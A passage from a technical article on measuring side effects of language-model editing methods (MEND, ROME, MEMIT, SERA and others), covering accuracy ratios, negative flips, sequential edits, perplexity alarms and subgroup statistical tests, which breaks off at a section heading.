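| Method | FEVER: ratio | FEVER: drawdown | FEVER: kept | zsRE: ratio | zsRE: drawdown | zsRE: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, last layer | 0.946 | 4.2 | 59% | 0.924 | 1.8 | 30% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 0.994 | 0.5 | 83% | 0.910 | 2.1 | 43% |
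| The same with a KL penalty | 1.011 | −0.8 | 49% | 0.925 | 1.7 | 39% |
| MEND | 0.652 | 26.8 | 6% | 0.000 | 23.1 | 0% |
| KE | 0.650 | 26.9 | 28% | 0.000 | 23.1 | 0% |
| SERA | 0.916 | 6.5 | 100% | 0.901 | 2.3 | 98% |
| Transformer-Patcher | 1.000 | 0.0 | 100% | 0.996 | 0.1 | 99% |

The KL penalty discourages fine-tuning from changing the model's predictions on a sample of earlier examples. KE is the learned editor from De Cao and colleagues. SERA is a simplified SERAC that returns the stored answer directly.

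SERA's ratios on the two tasks are nearly the same, but its drawdown is 6.5 points on FEVER and 2.3 on zsRE, because the zsRE model started with lower accuracy. The ratio shows what fraction of the original accuracy remains after editing, and drawdown shows how many more users out of a hundred will get a wrong answer. Readers can calculate both if a paper reports the raw accuracies before and after editing.

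### Gains that cancel losses

Both measures count only net change. A *negative flip* is a test item that the pre-edit model answered correctly and the post-edit model gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. If $n_{-}$ and $n_{+}$ are the numbers of each, and the pre-edit model got $c$ items right, then:

$$R = 1 + \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{c}$$

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. One edit produces 5 negative flips and 5 positive ones, and another produces 120 of each. Both edits have a ratio of 1 and a drawdown of 0, but the second makes 15% of the originally correct answers wrong.

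*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that after 50 MEMIT edits, Llama2-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 14.4% to 15.1%, a ratio of 1.05. Yet the edited model failed a problem that the unedited model had solved. The problem asks for a program's total downloads over three months, given 60 in the first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer in the third than in the second. The edited model left out the first month and answered 306 instead of 366.

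The same arithmetic limits what the 1.011 in the FEVER table can show. The test set has 10,444 claims, and the average number of correct answers rose from about 8,031 to about 8,120, a net gain of 89. The number of negative flips could be anything from 0 to 2,324. The upper figure is hardly plausible, because the edited model would have to fix every one of its old mistakes while making 2,324 new ones, but a few hundred would be consistent with the ratio. The gain may be real, since fine-tuning on corrected mistakes is a form of extra training, but it is small, equal to the ratio's standard deviation between runs (0.011).

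Counting flips takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator has already run both models on every item and only has to save the individual answers instead of the totals. The *negative flip rate*, $n_{-}/c$, is the share of originally correct answers that the edit made wrong. It matters for subgroups too, because an edit may help some people and harm others.

### The ratio has no fixed floor

A ratio of 0.65 on FEVER probably means that the model lost all of its ability, rather than about a third of it. FEVER has only two labels, so random guessing gets about 50% right, and 50% divided by 76.9% is 0.65. MEND and KE ended with accuracies of 50.1% and 50.0%. On zsRE, where guessing almost never produces the right answer, both scored 0.

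On FEVER's training examples, MEND's accuracy ratio was 0.349 and KE's was 0.486, which is 32.8% and 45.7% accuracy from a baseline of 94.1%. Guessing at random between the two labels gives about 50% however common each label is, so MEND's model did worse than guessing. It may have been giving the same answer to every claim, which would explain this if that answer is right for half of the test claims and for fewer of the training claims. An evaluator can check for this by reporting how common each label is and how often the edited model chooses it.

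Subtracting the guessing level $g$ from both accuracies gives a ratio that reaches 0 when the model is only guessing:

$$R_g = \frac{A' - g}{A - g}$$

If the test labels are balanced, correcting for chance lowers MEND's accuracy ratio from 0.652 to less than 0.01 and SERA's from 0.916 to 0.76, so SERA lost about a quarter of the model's accuracy above chance. Chance also limits drawdown, which on FEVER can't go much above 27 points unless the model does worse than guessing. A drawdown of 27 points there means the model has lost all of its accuracy above chance.

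### Scoring a long run of edits

Many tests make one edit, score it, and restore the original weights before making the next. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, separate two choices that such tests can hide, which are whether to make one edit or several in succession, and whether each edit inserts one fact or a batch. Testing a method a thousand times on a fresh copy of the model therefore doesn't measure how a model performs when it holds a thousand edits at once.

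In a sequence, it also matters when the evaluator checks each edit. Write $f_t$ for the model just after edit $t$. The evaluator can score each edit at once, or wait and score all of them on the final model:

$$\text{success at once} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f_t(x_t)=y_t\right], \qquad \text{edit retain rate} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[f_T(x_t)=y_t\right]$$

*Transformer-Patcher* introduced the second measure, on the grounds that a repaired mistake should not come back. All three kinds of fine-tuning in the table had a perfect score immediately after editing. But with the KL penalty, the FEVER model lost 51% of its edits by the end of the run, even though its accuracy ratio was the best in the table. The ratio doesn't reflect this loss because the test set doesn't contain the edits.

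The researchers also ran the whole stream without splitting it up. The unedited models made 1,231 mistakes on FEVER's stream and 2,766 on zsRE's:

| Method | Task | Edits made | Kept at the end | Test ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | FEVER | 1,250 | 16% | 1.002 |
| SERA | FEVER | 1,588 | 100% | 0.709 |
| Transformer-Patcher | FEVER | 998 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | zsRE | 2,821 | 14% | 0.974 |
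| SERA | zsRE | 3,558 | 97% | 0.694 |
| Transformer-Patcher | zsRE | 2,308 | 97% | 0.948 |

The procedure edits the model only when it gets an example wrong, so the number of edits is also informative. Compared with the number of mistakes the original model made on FEVER, SERA needed 357 more edits, so the edited model mislabelled at least 357 claims that the original would have labelled correctly. Transformer-Patcher needed 233 fewer, so its earlier edits must have fixed at least that many mistakes. Fine-tuning needed 19 more, so it caused at least 19 negative flips in the stream, even though its test ratio was above 1.

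SERA's FEVER ratio also fell in longer runs, from a seemingly tolerable 0.916 after about 63 edits to 0.709 after 1,588. Transformer-Patcher declined much less, but its zsRE ratio on training examples still fell from 0.997 to 0.912.

One variant of Transformer-Patcher shows why an overall check is needed as well as tests of reliability and generalization. The method trains each added neuron to stay inactive on a large store of earlier inputs. Without that part of the training, 99% of zsRE edits still succeeded immediately and success on rephrasings rose from 82% to 94%, but the test ratio fell to 0.154. The added neurons activated too easily, which helped on rephrasings but spoiled the answers to almost all other inputs.

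### QAEdit after a thousand edits

Yang and colleagues applied their stricter, real-world test to 1,000 successive QAEdit edits, made one at a time. They chose questions that all three models had originally got wrong. Each cell gives reliability, then locality, in percent:

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 53.1 / 7.2 | 45.4 / 20.4 | 22.9 / 0.4 |
| MEND | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | – |
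| ROME | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 2.8 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| GRACE | 1.5 / 100 | 1.8 / 100 | 2.2 / 100 |
| WISE | 19.5 / 18.4 | 6.0 / 0.3 | 7.2 / 10.4 |

The paper reports an average reliability of 9.3% without FT-M, but the figures in the table give that average only when FT-M is included. Without FT-M, the average is 2.8%. Average locality is 21.3%, mostly because of GRACE, which leaves unrelated answers unchanged but also fails to make the edits. Average locality for the other methods is about 4%.

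FT-M, the simplest method in the table, is the only one that keeps a substantial share of its edits, but it corrupts most unrelated answers. ROME and MEMIT do much better than WISE with one edit at a time but fall close to zero after a thousand, so a ranking based on single edits does not predict how methods perform over a long sequence.

Grouping the edits into batches helped some methods and hurt others. MEMIT did best when it inserted all 1,000 facts at once, while FT-M did best inserting them one at a time. On Llama-3-8b, no method reached 30% after 1,000 edits.

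To find when editing began to fail, Yang and colleagues split 100 questions into five batches of 20 and inserted them into Llama-3-8b with MEMIT, retesting all earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch started high, then dropped sharply as later batches were added. Later batches also had lower success when they were first tested. These are separate problems because a model can lose old edits while still taking in new ones, and a single score at the end mixes the two. Testing after each batch separates them but requires more runs.

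### What general benchmarks showed in 2024

A single test set can miss the loss of abilities it doesn't test, so researchers also run edited models on suites of general benchmarks. Gu and colleagues used eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarization, dialogue, sentiment analysis and question answering. They applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, with random zsRE facts as the edits.

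Scores gradually fell as edits accumulated. KN, a method that looks for individual neurons linked to a fact and changes them, was the most extreme case. A single KN edit altered less than 1% of LLaMA-1's parameters but reduced its score on every task to nearly zero.

Gu and colleagues blamed excessive changes to the weights. When they edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, one edit changed 20% of the affected weights by more than 7.7% of their original size. After 15 edits, 73% had changed by that much. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the 40% of weight changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the others to zero. RECT preserved over 94% of reliability and generalization and protected most of the eight abilities, though sentiment analysis remained a problem. They left open whether it would work for longer sequences of edits.

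Li and colleagues ran longer sequences of CounterFact edits. The table shows Llama2-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many school and university subjects. The unedited model scores 45.9%, and random guessing among the four options would score 25%.

| Method | 20 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 44.2% | 27.0% | 0.1% | – | – |
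| MEMIT | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 38.2% | 24.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PMET | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| MEND | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 45.7% |

Performance drops abruptly. The model edited with MEMIT scores almost as well as the unedited model after 100 edits but scores zero after 500, so a test that stopped at 100 would have missed the failure. The zeros are below chance because the models no longer choose any of the options. After 100 ROME edits, Llama2-7B answered the problem about downloads with "4. 4. 4. 4." and kept repeating it. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models returned empty strings or random characters for any input.

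PMET and MEND look safe in this comparison, but Li and colleagues did not account for edit success, so a method that changes nothing would also keep 45.7%. PMET's result doesn't carry over to Mistral-7B, where the score fell from 62.0% after 10 edits to 0 after 20. MEND's result is harder to believe, because the model it edited on QAEdit had no reliability or locality left after 1,000 edits. GRACE's results conflict in the other direction, with perfect locality on QAEdit but an MMLU score of zero here. Both studies used Llama-2 models of the same size, so differences in settings or code are the most likely explanation. Li and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on each method's settings.

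In one family of models ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models lost ability more slowly under ROME, but size made little difference under MEMIT. Instruction-tuned models also declined more slowly than base models. After 50 ROME edits, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B kept 77% of its MMLU score, while the base version kept 62%.

On two safety benchmarks, many methods scored better after 100 edits than before. Li and colleagues suspect that the edits badly disrupted the model rather than making it safer. One benchmark is a choice between two labels, so a model that does poorly on it can improve just by guessing.

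### Perplexity as a cheap alarm

Running a benchmark suite after every edit would take far too long. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, proposed measuring *perplexity* instead, which shows how badly the model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $L$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_L$:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ln P'(w_j \mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})\right)$$

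Perplexity can be measured on plain text, without questions or answers. One test set has 10,000 English sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, with a subset of 50 for quick checks. The unedited Llama2-7b has a perplexity of 37 on these sentences, which means it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely tokens.

To test whether perplexity tracks a model's ability, one study used various editing methods to produce 23 damaged versions of each of three models, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000. The higher the perplexity, the worse the versions did on benchmarks. The study set its warning threshold at a perplexity of 1,000.

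They then made single ROME edits from CounterFact, restoring the model each time, and found that a few wrecked it: 77 edits for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama2-7b. That is under 1% of the edits, which would explain why earlier work based on averages and samples had missed them. With the two GPT models, the dangerous edits were mostly about subjects named by one common word at the start of the prompt. Changing the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft was one of them:

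| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Locality | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion's maker, from Apple to Microsoft | 1 | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Vanderbilt University's location, from Nashville to Toronto | 0 | 68 | 70.8% |

PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, so 54.6% is little better than guessing. The locality score is the reverse of what it should be in both cases, because it depends on whether the answer to one unrelated question changed.

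These single-edit collapses may be partly due to ROME's code rather than its underlying method. Yang and colleagues (2025) switched to a refined version because the original computed the representation of a subject inconsistently. But the refined version scored 0.1% after 1,000 QAEdit edits, so it didn't prevent failure over long sequences.

The alarm also has a blind spot. In the 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary CounterFact edits to Llama2-7b with MEMIT. Perplexity rose from 37 to 100, a tenth of the alarm level, and they concluded that the method had preserved the model's abilities. Their benchmark scores tell against this. The last two columns give the accuracy ratio and the version with guessing subtracted:

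| Benchmark | Before | After | Guessing | $R$ | $R_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 78.5% | 70.7% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 57.1% | 47.5% | 25% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| MMLU, four subjects | 36.9% | 28.3% | 25% | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.1% | 49.2% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension) | 20.4% | 6.9% | 0% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
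| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 18.6% | 1.2% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

An evaluator who ran only PIQA would report that the model had kept 90% of its accuracy, even though it had almost lost the ability to answer factual questions. This difference between benchmarks is also evidence against Li and colleagues' finding that editing harms different abilities to roughly the same extent. Some of the similarity they found may come from models so broken that they score zero on everything.

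An alarm set at a perplexity of 1,000 catches a model that can no longer write, as its designers intended. To catch milder damage, an evaluator could compare perplexity with the unedited model's. MEMIT's 107 edits raised perplexity to 2.7 times its original value. The same number of ROME edits left it almost unchanged, and accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 18.6% to 17.3%. One comparison isn't enough to set a new threshold, but it suggests running the benchmarks well before perplexity reaches 1,000. Because all the test sentences are in English, the alarm might also miss damage confined to another language.

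### Robustness to changed data

An edited model can keep its accuracy on a standard test set and still get worse on data that look different from that set. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested this with image classifiers in *Edit at your own risk*. In one task, the edit teaches a classifier to recognize vehicles on snow instead of on roads. They then blurred or otherwise corrupted the test images, and in other tests replaced photographs with paintings and drawings.

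They calculated two penalties. With $\tilde{D}$ for the changed version of a test set $D$:

$$\text{original-task penalty} = \text{Acc}(f', \tilde{D}_{\text{orig}}) - \text{Acc}(f, \tilde{D}_{\text{orig}})$$

$$\text{edit-task penalty} = \text{Acc}(f', \tilde{D}_{\text{edit}}) - \text{Acc}(f', D_{\text{edit}})$$

The original-task penalty is drawdown measured on changed data, with the sign reversed. In the snow example, it compares the edited and unedited models on blurred pictures of all classes, including dogs. The edit-task penalty uses only the edited model and compares its performance on blurred and sharp pictures of vehicles on snow, to check whether the edit still works after blurring.

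Both penalties were negative for every editing method in the main experiments, which Brown and colleagues interpret as a loss of robustness. The original-task penalty supports this interpretation better. Nearly any classifier does worse on blurred images, so a negative edit-task penalty would be normal even if editing had done no harm. The original-task penalty is less flawed, but it includes any accuracy the model also lost on sharp images. In an invented example, an edit lowers accuracy from 75% to 74% on sharp images and from 50% to 44% on blurred ones. The original-task penalty is 6 points, of which 5 are specific to blurred images. The accuracy ratio on sharp images alone would be 0.99, which does not reflect the larger loss on blurred images.

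Methods that changed fewer weights generally kept more robustness, but the choice of layer also mattered, and for some layers a single-layer edit did worse than retraining the whole model. Brown and colleagues also mixed the weights from before and after the edit, $(1-\alpha)W + \alpha W'$, varying $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. As $\alpha$ increased, accuracy on the edit task generally rose while accuracy on the original task fell. The resulting curve is more useful to an evaluator than a single point because it shows how much two methods damage the model at the same level of edit success, whereas comparing single points makes the method that makes weaker edits look safer.

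### Whether newer editors avoid the decline

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, offer an explanation for the sudden collapse of locate-then-edit methods. As in MEMIT's formula, $W$ is the edited matrix and $k$ represents a subject. An edit changes the matrix's output for $k$ from $v_{\text{old}}$ to $v_{\text{new}}$. In the simplest version of the update, the overall size of the matrix after edit $n$ is:

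$$\|W_n\|^2 = \|W_{n-1}\|^2 + \frac{\|v_{\text{new}}\|^2 - \|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

The matrix grows whenever the new output is longer than the old output, $v_{\text{old}}$. In the experiments it usually was, and a larger matrix led to still longer outputs at the next edit. This feedback makes the weights grow roughly exponentially, which is consistent with the sudden drop in MMLU scores. The remedy is to rescale every new output to a fixed length measured on the unedited model. If the matrix becomes too large, $v_{\text{old}}$ is longer than this fixed length, so the next edit shrinks the matrix.

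They made 20,877 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, one at a time. Success here means only that the right one of two answers is more probable:

| Method | Edit prompts | Rephrasings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
| MEMIT | 51.0% | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| RECT | 49.9% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| UltraEdit | 60.1% | 52.9% | 43.9% |
| RLEdit | 65.4% | 49.2% | 47.9% |
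| Norm anchoring | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |

MEMIT and RECT score about 50% in every column, as ROME did after 10,000 edits to GPT-J. For each method, the scores for edit prompts and neighbours add up to 100%, as they must if the prompt no longer affects which answer the model ranks higher. Gu and colleagues had left open how RECT would perform on longer sequences of edits, and here it fails.

On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the scores of models edited with MEMIT, RECT, AlphaEdit and the related method PRUNE fell to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits. With norm anchoring, most scores stayed stable through all 20,877 edits, although they declined noticeably on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. So general abilities don't have to collapse, at least for this family of methods on models of this size.

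The GLUE scores held up, but success on neighbours still fell by 29 points, which means that many answers close to the edits changed. The benefit of norm anchoring also depends on the editing method it is added to. It moved the point of collapse from about 4,000 edits to beyond 21,000 for AlphaEdit, but only from 400 to 1,500 for MEMIT. The GLUE comparison leaves out UltraEdit and RLEdit, the two newer editors designed for long sequences of edits.

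The choice of model can affect the results as much as the choice of editing method. After 19,086 zsRE edits, AlphaEdit without norm anchoring scored 22.3% on the edit prompts with Llama3-8B and 97.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and colleagues got a slightly lower score, 96.8%, with norm anchoring on Qwen2.5-7B.

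## Measuring damage group by group

An accuracy ratio calculated over a whole test set can stay at 1 while one subgroup loses half of its correct answers, because gains in other groups can offset the loss. The overall ratio is most likely to miss damage to groups that contributed few of the correct answers before the edit.

### The overall ratio as a weighted average

Suppose each test item belongs to exactly one subgroup. Subgroup $g$ has $n_g$ items, and the model's accuracy on them is $A_g$ before the edit and $A'_g$ after it, so the subgroup's own ratio is $R_g = A'_g / A_g$. Writing $A'_g$ as $A_g R_g$ in the overall ratio gives:

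$$R = \frac{\sum_g n_g A'_g}{\sum_h n_h A_h} = \sum_g w_g R_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{n_g A_g}{\sum_h n_h A_h}$$

The overall ratio is therefore a weighted average of the subgroup ratios, where each subgroup's weight $w_g$ is its share of the answers the model got right before the edit. A small group has little weight, and even less if the model was already doing badly on it.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 items:

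| Group | Items | Correct before | Correct after | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 9,600 | 8,640 (90%) | 8,784 (91.5%) | 1.0167 | 96.9% |
| Small | 400 | 280 (70%) | 140 (35%) | 0.5 | 3.1% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,920 | 8,924 | 1.0004 | 100% |

The large group gains 144 correct answers and the small group loses 140, so the overall ratio is 1.0004. If the small group had lost all its correct answers and the large group had stayed the same, the ratio would still have been 0.969. If the small group had started at 20% accuracy instead of 70%, its weight would have been 0.9%, and losing all its correct answers would have lowered the ratio by less than 0.01.

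Some fairness criteria have a similar weakness. One multiplies a group's distance from average performance by its share of the population and requires the product to stay below a tolerance. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object that this lowers the standard for minorities. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model can get everything wrong for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. They also object that it discourages people from collecting data on small groups. The accuracy ratio discourages this too. If the test set had 4,000 items from the small group instead of 400, the same edit would have a ratio of 0.89.

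### Choosing the groups

An evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the results, because anyone who searches enough groups afterwards will find one whose score fell by chance. The choice depends on who could be harmed and what the edit is likely to affect.

Who an edit could harm depends on how the model is used. For a service that answers questions about people, it makes sense to group questions by attributes such as the gender and nationality of the person in the question and the language of the question. The records in zsRE and CounterFact have no fields for these attributes, so the evaluator has to add them or use a test set designed to study demographic effects of editing, such as SeeSaw-CF.

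The most direct evidence of what an edit affects comes from *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, by Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025). They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts that linked 200 entities through 50 relations, so they knew exactly what each model had learned. They then edited facts with ROME. The edited models kept only 17% to 57% of the other facts about the edited subject, but at least 99% of the facts with the same relation and a different subject. This suggests that checks for damage from the Grete Stern edit should start with all the model's other facts about Stern.

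In all six models, the facts about the edited subject that changed had relations more similar to the edited relation than those of facts that stayed the same. Answers about Stern's children or partners should therefore be more likely to change than answers about Stern's cameras. The paper also reports that changed facts had answers in more crowded regions of the model's internal space, but most of these differences were tiny, and in one model the difference was reversed.

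Edits to well-connected subjects did more damage overall. In the more realistic of the two networks of facts, the rank correlation between a subject's number of connections and the damage was 0.82 to 0.94. This is partly because an edit that mostly harms facts about its own subject can do more harm when there are more such facts. The correlation is still a good reason to test more questions after editing a fact about a famous person.

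These were small models with one-token facts, edited by a single method. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts also share the edited relation, and ordinary models' answers to many of them did change after long runs of edits. Facts with the same relation therefore still need their own group.

### What to report for each group

Accuracies alone don't give the number of flips, so suppose that the small group had 150 negative flips and 10 positive ones, and the large group 96 and 240:

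| Group | Ratio | Change, in points | 95% interval | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.017 | +1.5 | +1.1 to +1.9 | 96 | 240 |
| Small | 0.5 | −35 | −40 to −30 | 150 | 10 |
| All | 1.0004 | +0.04 | −0.4 to +0.5 | 246 | 250 |

The ratio and the change in points can rank groups in opposite orders. A group that falls from 90% to 80% loses 10 points and has a ratio of 0.89. A group that falls from 20% to 12% loses only 8 points but has a ratio of 0.60.

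*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g A'_g$$

Worst-group accuracy is a common measure on image collections such as Waterbirds and CelebA. In the example, it falls from 70% to 35%. The evaluator needs the figure from before the edit, because 35% alone could reflect a problem that already existed. The measure also misses damage to any group that isn't the worst. If the worst group stays at 70%, another can fall from 95% to 75% without changing the result, so the evaluator should also report the largest fall in any group.

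With many small groups, the lowest observed accuracy is likely to be below that group's true accuracy. If 20 groups have 40 items each and the model's true accuracy is 70% on all of them, the worst group will typically score about 56% by chance.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest using the ends of each group's confidence interval instead. The model very probably reaches the lowest of the lower ends for every group, and the lowest of the upper ends is a level still consistent with the data. For the small group, their formula gives a lower end of 31% and an upper end of 39%. The lower end suits a developer who has to show that a model is safe, while a critic who has to show that it is unsafe would use the upper end.

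They concede that using the upper end of the interval may reward people for collecting less data, because less data widens the interval and raises its upper end. In their experiments, the upper end tended to rise with more data anyway, but they also used the extra data to train the models. Extra test items don't improve an edited model, so for model editing the incentive to collect less data remains.

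### Testing the same items twice

The pre-edit and post-edit models answer the same questions, so their accuracies are not independent. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test, which statisticians have used since 1947 for before-and-after comparisons. It ignores every item on which both models were right or both were wrong. If the change had no effect on accuracy, each remaining item would be equally likely to flip in either direction, like a fair coin. With $n_-$ negative and $n_+$ positive flips, the probability of at least $n_-$ negative flips by chance is:

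$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,n_- + n_+}} \sum_{k=n_-}^{n_- + n_+} \binom{n_- + n_+}{k}$$

Treating a model's accuracies before and after an edit as independent usually overstates the uncertainty in their difference. Kübler and colleagues tested models compressed to run faster, which raises the same statistical problem as editing. One compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy over 25,282 items. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.44 points, and the loss would be less than two standard errors. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, and the paired test gives $p$ = 0.00002.

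Rounding errors can cause flips even when the model hasn't changed. They flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of items when the researchers reran the same model or ran it on different hardware or software. An evaluator should therefore run the unedited model twice and use its flip rate as a baseline. The researchers also warn against treating a high flip rate as a sign of lower accuracy, since one compressed model flipped on 8.7% of items with no loss of accuracy. That warning is sound for compression, but an edit is supposed to leave out-of-scope answers alone, so a flip rate well above the baseline on those answers is a side effect even when the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out.

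### Groups with few items

Now suppose the test set has only 40 items from the small group, with everything else in proportion. The model gets 28 right before the edit and 14 after, with 15 negative flips and 1 positive flip. The group's weight drops to 0.3% and the overall ratio rises to 1.015, so the edit looks like a modest improvement.

The paired test still detects the damage, with $p$ = 17/65,536, or about 0.0003. The size of the damage is much less certain, with a 95% interval that now runs from a loss of 19 points to 51 points.

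Milder damage can go undetected in a small group. If accuracy on the 40 items falls from 70% to 60%, with 6 negative flips and 2 positive ones, then $p$ = 0.14. With ten times as many items and flips, $p$ would be below 0.00001.

The evaluator can work out in advance how many items a group needs. If $\delta$ is the fall in accuracy and $q$ is the share of items that flip, the power formula in Kübler and colleagues' paper implies that detecting the fall four times out of five, at the usual 5% level, takes about this many items:

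$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,q}{\delta^2}$$

With a flip rate of 20%, the test needs about 124 items to reliably detect a 10-point fall. With 40 items, the smallest fall it can reliably detect is about 18 points.

Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If the model answered only four of a group's items correctly before the edit and gets all four wrong afterwards, $p$ is 1/16, which is above 5%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates a similar limit for comparisons between groups. For a group of a given size, it finds the smallest share of negative predictions that would be statistically significant evidence of disadvantage.

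The usual formula for the interval is also unreliable for small groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many test sets with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets 5 out of 5 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%. The Wilson interval, which they recommend along with Bayesian ones, runs from 57% to 100%. For paired comparisons on few items, every non-Bayesian method they tried gave intervals too narrow, so the range of 19 to 51 points above is probably too narrow.

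*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes reporting only the part of a disparity that chance can't explain. This *significant excess* is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. For the change in accuracy, it would be 30 points for the small group with 400 items and 19 points with 40. It would be zero for the 10-point fall with 40 items, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the edit did no harm. Averaging the excess over groups makes this worse, because the smallest groups contribute the most zeros. It is safer to label a group whose interval includes zero "unresolved" and print the raw change, the interval and the number of items.

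### Many groups at once

If an edit harms no group and an evaluator tests 20 separate groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 64%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of groups. Strong evidence of harm can still be significant after this correction. The result for the 40-item group with 15 negative flips and 1 positive would remain significant even if the group were one of 192.

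The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups that the evaluator flags. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies the condition below, and flags that group and all those before it:

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

Suppose six groups have p-values of 0.0003, 0.004, 0.021, 0.030, 0.20 and 0.60. Bonferroni's cutoff is 0.05/6 = 0.0083, so it flags two groups. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four, because the fourth-smallest value, 0.030, is below 4/6 × 0.05 = 0.033.

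*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves that its version of the procedure works for groups that don't overlap. Real groups often overlap, such as "women" and "women over 60". One alternative is to resample whole test items, which preserves the overlap. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) used resampling to correct for 158 overlapping groups of intensive-care patients.

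That audit compared two models that predict deaths in hospital. In nine groups, the models clearly differed in how well they ranked patients by risk, but no group met the full standard for high priority. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest score, but with 581 patients the group was too small to support a firm conclusion. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no real difference, the test produced a false positive 61% of the time. The ranking of groups was also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.03 between two parts of the data.

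A single test for the whole set of groups can hide damage if it pools their results, just as the overall ratio does. Kübler and colleagues describe a pooled test, which adds up all the flips, and a *max-drop test*, which takes the group with the most significant fall and simulates how often chance would produce one as large. In the example with 400 items, the pooled test compares 246 negative flips with 250 positive ones and gives $p$ = 0.59, while the max-drop test gives a p-value of practically zero.

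### Crossed traits

Damage can also appear only when two traits are considered together. Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions each about younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and the model gets 80% right in every group. An edit lowers accuracy to 70% for younger women and older men and raises it to 90% for the other two groups. Accuracy would still be 80% for women, men, younger people and older people when each is measured as a whole.

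Combining traits quickly makes the groups small, because $n$ yes-or-no traits produce $2^n$ groups. Himmelreich and colleagues give a European example with three yes-or-no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups. A test set of 10,000 items would average fewer than four items per group, too few to be conclusive even if the edit damaged the answer to every item in a group. In Adu Bonsu's audit, 75% of the single-trait groups had enough data, compared with 31% of the two-trait groups and none of the three-trait groups.

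The widest gaps between groups tend to have the weakest statistical support. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, found its largest gap when it crossed race with type of insurance. The smallest crossed groups had only 30 to 45 patients, and the audit did not test the crossed groups for significance. Chance also makes the gap between the best and worst of a dozen small groups wider than the gap between two large ones. *KAISEN* concludes that reporting only the gap misleads readers in one direction and reporting only the p-value misleads them in the other.

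A practical compromise is to test every group defined by a single trait, add a few groups that combine traits where there is a specific reason to expect harm, and collect more questions for those combined groups before testing.

### Groups nobody labelled

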